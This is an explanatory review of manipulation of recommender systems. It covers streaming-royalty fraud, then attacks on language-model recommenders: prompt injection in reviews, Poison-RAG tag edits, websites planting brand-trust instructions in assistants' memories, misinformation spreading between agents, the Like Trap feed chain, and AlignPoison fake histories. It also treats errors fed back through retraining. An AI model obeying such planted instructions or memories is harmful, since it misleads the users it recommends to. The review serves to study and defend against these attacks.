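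Danish prosecutors had already convicted a man who used bots to play 689 tracks. He received an 18-month sentence in March 2024, which an appeal court raised to two years in February 2025 after finding more extensive fraud. Two convictions are too few to show whether prison sentences reduce fake plays. Prosecution can punish the largest schemes, but Smith was sentenced nine years after he started, so services have to stop the payments much earlier.

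### When somebody else buys the plays

A musician can have thousands of fake plays without asking for them. Fraudsters may play an honest musician's songs to disguise the fake plays of their own, and a promotion company may promise to find real listeners but use bots instead. A rival could also buy fake plays of a musician's songs to get those songs removed. This would be cheap, because one account streaming at the rate of Smith's accounts could produce 10,000 plays in 16 days.

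When the streaming service challenged Smith in 2019, he said he had worked with promotion companies that claimed to be legitimate. He had also tried to sell fake plays to other musicians, so a service needs to investigate this defence before accepting or rejecting it.

Who gained from fake plays is a useful clue to who arranged them. Smith's accounts repeatedly played songs he owned, and he collected the royalties. If 10,000 fake plays suddenly appear on a song with 2,000 real ones, and the same accounts also play hundreds of unrelated musicians, the song's owner is much less likely to be responsible. A high share of fake plays doesn't prove guilt, because 83% of the plays in this example are fake even if the owner did nothing wrong. As with fake profiles in a film recommender, even an accurate detector will wrongly flag many honest musicians if few are dishonest.

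The service should therefore start by removing the fake plays from royalties, public counts and the recommender's training data, while leaving the song online with its 2,000 real plays. This takes away the benefit of fraud without giving a rival a way to suppress the song. The service should remove the song or fine the distributor only if it has evidence that the musician controlled the accounts or paid for the plays, because distributors can pass a fine on to a musician who never earned enough to cover it.

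## Language models as recommenders: planted text and repeated errors

A music service recommends songs largely from records of who played what, so a fraudster has to fake plays. A recommender built on a language model also uses product descriptions, reviews and notes about the user, and outsiders write some of that text. Operators may use the model to generate some of their later training data, which can then include its mistakes.

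Park, Lee and Lee (2026), in *EchoTrace*, counted four papers on these systems at leading conferences in 2023 and 39 in the first five months of 2026.

### What the model reads

Language models do several jobs in recommenders, and the job determines what an outsider can tamper with.

| What the language model does | What it reads | What an outsider may be able to write |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks items from their text | Descriptions, tags, reviews and a summary of the user's history | Item text and reviews |
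| Generates the identifier of the next item | The identifiers of items in the user's history | Clicks and purchases by fake accounts |
| Fills gaps in the data, for example by writing user profiles | Histories and item details | Item text, and histories of fake accounts |
| Plays the part of a user or an item | A memory of earlier interactions | Item descriptions and messages from other agents |
| Shops or browses for a person | Web pages, posts and saved preferences | Pages, posts and links |

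The best-known risk is prompt injection, where the model follows an instruction in text it should only read. A review might contain an instruction to rank the product first. Text can also mislead the model without containing an instruction. If a seller falsely describes a kettle as silent, the model may rank it higher for a customer who wants a quiet one, even if the model ignores any instructions in product text.

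### Changing a film's tags

Many text-based recommenders use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a collection for relevant text and passes the best matches to a language model. In *Poison-RAG*, Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia (2025) attacked a film recommender of this type. The recommender turns each film's text into a vector, combines the vectors of the films a user has rated, and looks for other films with similar vectors. A language model then reorders the results.

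The attacker could change one, three or five tags per film but not the title or genre. The aim was to make popular films less visible and obscure ones more visible. To choose a tag, the attack multiplies two numbers:

score = log(tag's frequency in the opposite popularity group / its frequency in the film's own group) × similarity between tag and film

Suppose a tag makes up 2% of the tags on popular films and 0.5% of those on obscure ones. For an obscure film, the tag's score is the log of the ratio of these shares (log 4, or 1.39) multiplied by the tag's similarity to the film. If the similarity is 0.5, the score is 0.69. A tag that is equally common in both groups scores zero, however similar it is to the film.

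The attack demoted popular films slightly but failed to promote obscure ones, which became even rarer in the recommendations. Changing one tag per film reduced a measure of bias towards popular films by 2% in one version of the recommender and 6% in another. Changing more tags made little difference. When the researchers drew tags from one pool for the whole catalogue instead of choosing them to suit each film, popular films usually gained.

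Nazary and colleagues also had a language model write a description of every film and extract tags from it, since about 70% of the films had no tags. They call this a partial defence because moderately popular films resisted manipulation well. But on the measure of popularity, the generated text made the recommender easier to manipulate. With that text in place, changing one tag per film cut the measure by 32%, from 1.36 to 0.93.

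The test used only 365 users and 3,079 films, and the attacker edited tags throughout the catalogue. The results are little evidence of how well the attack would work for a seller who can edit only a few product pages.

### Brand preferences in an assistant's memory

Assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT can save facts about a user for later conversations. Microsoft (2026) reported that businesses were trying to plant recommendations among these saved facts. Over 60 days, its researchers examined links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, including some health and finance companies.

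In a typical case, a company's website had a button that offered an AI summary of the page. Clicking it opened the reader's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses. Anyone can get free tools that add such buttons.

This is good evidence of attempts, but not of effects. For an attempt to work, someone has to click the button, the assistant has to save the note, and the note has to change a later recommendation. Microsoft demonstrates the saving step by getting a fictional website into an assistant's stored memories. It doesn't report how many people clicked, how many notes assistants saved in practice, or whether any recommendation changed. It says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could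 no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour.

An operator could measure the note's effect by putting the same shopping questions to two copies of an assistant, one with the note and one without. If the brand came up in 30 of 100 answers without the note and 45 of 100 with it, the difference would be 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13, so a convincing test would need several hundred questions.

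### Planted ideas that spread between agents

Some experimental recommenders give every user and every item its own language model agent with a memory, so a planted idea can spread between agents. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Amazon and Oxford, measured how far such an idea spreads in a system with 100 users and 50 to 200 films.

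In the standard version, a user agent chooses between two films each turn. Both film agents then revise their descriptions, and the user agent revises its record of what the user likes. A misleading film description can therefore enter that record, influence the descriptions of films the user agent sees later, and reach other users through those descriptions.

The attacker in the main experiments controlled a quarter of the user agents and a quarter of the film agents, far more than the 1% common in tests with fake profiles. These agents spread obscure concepts, such as little-known film genres. A separate language model then judged whether each concept had reached the other agents' memories.

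The table shows what share of these other agents had picked up the planted material in the standard version, with and without a defence.

| Attack | Defence | Users, undefended | Users, defended | Films, undefended | Films, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading misinformation | G-Safeguard | 32.2% | 5.9% | 62.5% | 47.4% |
| Planting ideas in well-connected films | T-Guard | 64.5% | 50.0% | 73.7% | 52.6% |

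G-Safeguard learns from labelled attacks to recognise hostile agents, then stops them from passing anything on. It protected user agents well but film agents poorly. When each user agent saw only one film per turn, slightly more film agents picked up the misinformation with the defence than without it (59.9% against 56.6%). T-Guard traces how suspect material may have spread and limits what suspicious agents can write to memory. BlindGuard works without labelled attacks, but it did little for film agents except in the smallest catalogue. M-Guard monitors important agents more closely and also reduced the spread.

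Planted ideas spread much further than odd wording. After each turn, the agents rewrite their memories as plain summaries, which removes odd wording but keeps the meaning. Ordinary interactions could overwrite a planted idea, and systems built on newer language models were harder to contaminate.

The rates of spread and recovery determine where contamination levels off. Suppose that each contaminated agent passes an idea to 0.3 others per turn when nobody else has it, and that 20% of contaminated agents lose it each turn. The idea spreads until a third of the agents have it, when new spread equals loss: 0.3 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.2. If 40% lost it each turn, it would die out unless the attacker kept planting it. Hu and colleagues tried to predict their results with an epidemic model of this kind, but it worked unevenly, and they consider it too simple.

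The study counts memories that contain the planted material, but a contaminated memory may not change the recommendation. The study also doesn't measure whether the defences make recommendations worse for honest users.

### Leading an agent through its own likes

People have begun to let agents run their social media accounts. An agent that likes posts trains its own feed, and Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, show how an attacker could exploit this on a simulated platform. The platform scores each post as follows:

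score = similarity to the user's profile × (1 + average similarity to the last five liked posts)

The attacker knows the profile and plants posts in five stages. Posts in the first stage closely match the profile, and each later stage matches it a little less. Liking posts from one stage raises the scores of posts in the next.

Suppose an ordinary post needs a profile similarity of 0.80 to reach the feed, and a last-stage planted post has only 0.68. Before the agent likes anything, the planted post ranks below the ordinary one. After the agent has liked five earlier planted posts, the last-stage post might have an average similarity to them of 0.95, compared with 0.60 for the ordinary post. The planted post then scores 0.68 × 1.95 = 1.33, which is higher than the ordinary post's 0.80 × 1.60 = 1.28.

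In the main experiment, the researchers gave agents 50 user profiles and a pool of 2,000 ordinary posts. At the start, they also added 200 planted posts for each profile. Each agent browsed ten posts per round for 400 rounds. Across six language models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4 pro, last-stage posts first filled half the feed after 179 to 247 rounds on average. Between 48 and 68 of the 200 planted posts became candidates for the feed even though their match to the profile was too weak to qualify them on its own.

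The attack worked even though GPT-5.4-nano liked the planted posts about as often as ordinary ones. It also worked on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, when the researchers connected the assistant to the simulated platform.

When Xing and colleagues told agents to prefer novelty, planted posts took over the feed later, and the agents liked far fewer of the weakly matching ones. Telling agents to favour posts like those they had already liked had the opposite effect. Reducing the weight the platform gave to past likes delayed the later stages.

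A real platform would be harder to attack. The planted posts made up 9% of this small pool, and the simulation ignored how recent posts were and how other people had reacted to them. There is also a limit to how far the chain can lead. In the example above, the researchers' analysis implies that a post with a profile similarity below about 0.59 could not get a place. They measured what the agent saw and liked, but not whether it then did anything harmful.

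### Fake histories in generative recommenders

Generative recommenders produce recommendations directly instead of scoring a list of candidates. They give each item a short code based on its features, and a language model learns from sequences of these codes in users' histories. To recommend an item, the model generates the next code piece by piece, much as a chatbot generates a sentence, and the system looks up the matching item. Large short-video platforms already use one such system, OneRec.

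*AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) attacks such a recommender without changing any item text. It adds fake histories in which a popular "trigger" item comes just before the target item. This is the generative version of sending fake visitors to both the kettle and the toaster. To choose the items that come before the trigger, the attack queries the recommender to find common sequences that already lead towards it.

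The table shows how much more often the target appeared in the top ten for users whose latest item was the trigger. The percentages in the headings are the share of the training data that consisted of fake histories.

| Data | Best simpler attack, 0.5% | AlignPoison, 0.5% | AlignPoison, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial products | +22.7 points | +36.7 points | +52.4 points |
| Office products | +15.0 points | +21.5 points | +33.9 points |
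| Short videos | +11.3 points | +23.2 points | +23.0 points |

These effects are large but limited to a narrow group. If 1% of a shop's customers had just bought the trigger, a rise of 36.7 percentage points among them would put the target in the top ten for another 0.37% of all customers. Recommendations for everyone else stayed about as accurate as before, so the operator's usual measures would hardly change.

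Most of the attack's effect comes from pairing the target with the trigger. For industrial products, with 1% fake histories, listing random items followed by the target raised the target's top-ten rate by 0.1 points, while inserting the trigger before the target raised it by 43.3 points. For office products, this crude method did almost as well as AlignPoison (33.5 against 33.9).

An existing detector of fake profiles did no better than picking accounts at random. When Zhang and colleagues set it to flag 1% of real users, it caught between 0% and 1.2% of the fake ones. Limiting queries would help only somewhat. On the video data, with 0.5% fake histories, an attacker limited to 20 queries still achieved an 18.4-point rise.

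### Invented profiles and five rounds of retraining

A language model's errors can also corrupt a recommender without any attacker. *Echoes in the Loop* (Park and colleagues, first published in February 2026) traces these errors by the model's role and by the stage at which they appear. It covers three systems. In one, GPT-4o invents purchases of new items to fill gaps in the training data. In another, it writes profiles of users and items. In the third, an older and smaller model, OPT-6.7B, recommends items by generating their titles.

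The researchers first compare the generated content with the real data, then examine the recommendations, and finally follow both through five periods of simulated use. In each period, the system recommends as many items to each active user as that person actually chose during it. The simulation records every recommendation as a choice, adds it to the data and retrains the system. This corresponds to full adoption in the simulated shop described earlier.

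On MovieLens data, 93% of the generated profiles had the wrong occupation, 74% the wrong age group and 25% the wrong gender. Even the gender figure is poor, since about 72% of people in the full dataset are men and always guessing "male" would be wrong only about 28% of the time. Many users were labelled "film critics", an occupation that doesn't exist in the dataset. Errors like these are unsurprising, because nobody could reliably infer a person's job from their film ratings, but they are a problem because the recommender then trains on the guesses as if they were facts.

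Errors in the recommendations were easier to spot than errors in the user profiles. The system that generated titles recommended items that weren't in the catalogue 4% of the time for films, 7% for books and 13% for businesses on the review site Yelp. An operator can catch these by checking each title against the catalogue, but has no similar list for catching a user profile that is plausible but false.

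Over the five periods, most profile errors persisted rather than growing quickly. The share of MovieLens users with a male profile rose from 85.9% to 86.8%, and the error rate for occupations stayed above 93%. The bias towards popular items kept increasing. In the title-generating system, the distance between the vectors of two groups of users grew from 3.7 to 9.3, while a conventional recommender showed little or no separation. It's unclear what this separation means for users, because both groups had nearly the same tastes in film genres.

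Park and colleagues suspect that the system was increasingly relying on its own output. For 86% to 92% of users, the item in their history that the model weighted most was one the system had recommended. But when real choices replaced half of the simulated ones, the figure fell to 45% to 65%, which is roughly what we would expect if the model gave most weight to recent items, whatever their source.

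Real choices improved the recommendations. On MovieLens, the title-generating system's recall (the share of people's real choices that it recommended) fell by up to 6% over the five periods when no choices were real, but rose by 24% when half were. Real choices also reduced the biases and invented facts but didn't eliminate them. The generated content had similar kinds of errors when Claude Haiku 4.5 or Qwen3-14B replaced GPT-4o.

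### How well the defences work

The standard defence against prompt injection is to separate instructions from item data. Microsoft says it filters known attack patterns and distinguishes user instructions from outside content, but it gives no success rates. Separation can't stop the altered tags, the chain of posts or the fake histories, because none of them needs to contain an instruction. It is also harder to apply to the summary buttons, because they put the planted request in the box where the user normally types, and the assistant has to detect that a website filled it in.

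*Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (2025) finds that carefully altered item text can change recommendations, and calls for checks on the text's origin. If a shop recorded where each piece of text came from, it could give a seller's claim less weight than a laboratory measurement. The record can't show whether the claim is true, and a dishonest seller can recruit reviewers whose text looks independent. To counter the feedback loop, the record could also mark which parts of a profile the user stated and which the model guessed, so that engineers can leave out the guesses when they retrain.

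Limits on memory have the most direct experimental support, from the T-Guard tests, though half of the user agents in the standard version still picked up the planted material. A sensible rule for a personal assistant would be to ask before saving any lasting preference that came from a link or web page, and to show its source. Copilot lets users view and delete saved memories, but this helps only those who think to check.

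An operator can also compare rankings made with and without the seller's text. If a toaster ranks third with its description but fortieth on price, specifications and verified purchases alone, someone should read the description. It may contain useful facts that the other data lack. Replacing it with a neutral summary may not remove an attack, since planted ideas survived rewriting in the agent experiments. The comparison would miss attacks that use fake histories.

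There is only indirect evidence for keeping generated data out of training. Park and colleagues replaced half of the simulated choices with real ones but didn't test removing the generated profiles. An operator could test this by training two copies of the recommender, one with the profiles and one without, and comparing them over several rounds.

None of these studies tested a defence against an attacker who knew about it and changed tactics. Hu and colleagues leave that to future work, and Zhang and colleagues leave a systematic study of defences to others. The novelty setting in *The Like Trap* is a good candidate for such a test, because an attacker could respond by planting more varied posts. Operators should repeat their tests whenever they change the language model. Newer models resisted planted ideas better in the agent experiments, but stronger models ran more effective fake-rating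 campaigns in the film recommender.
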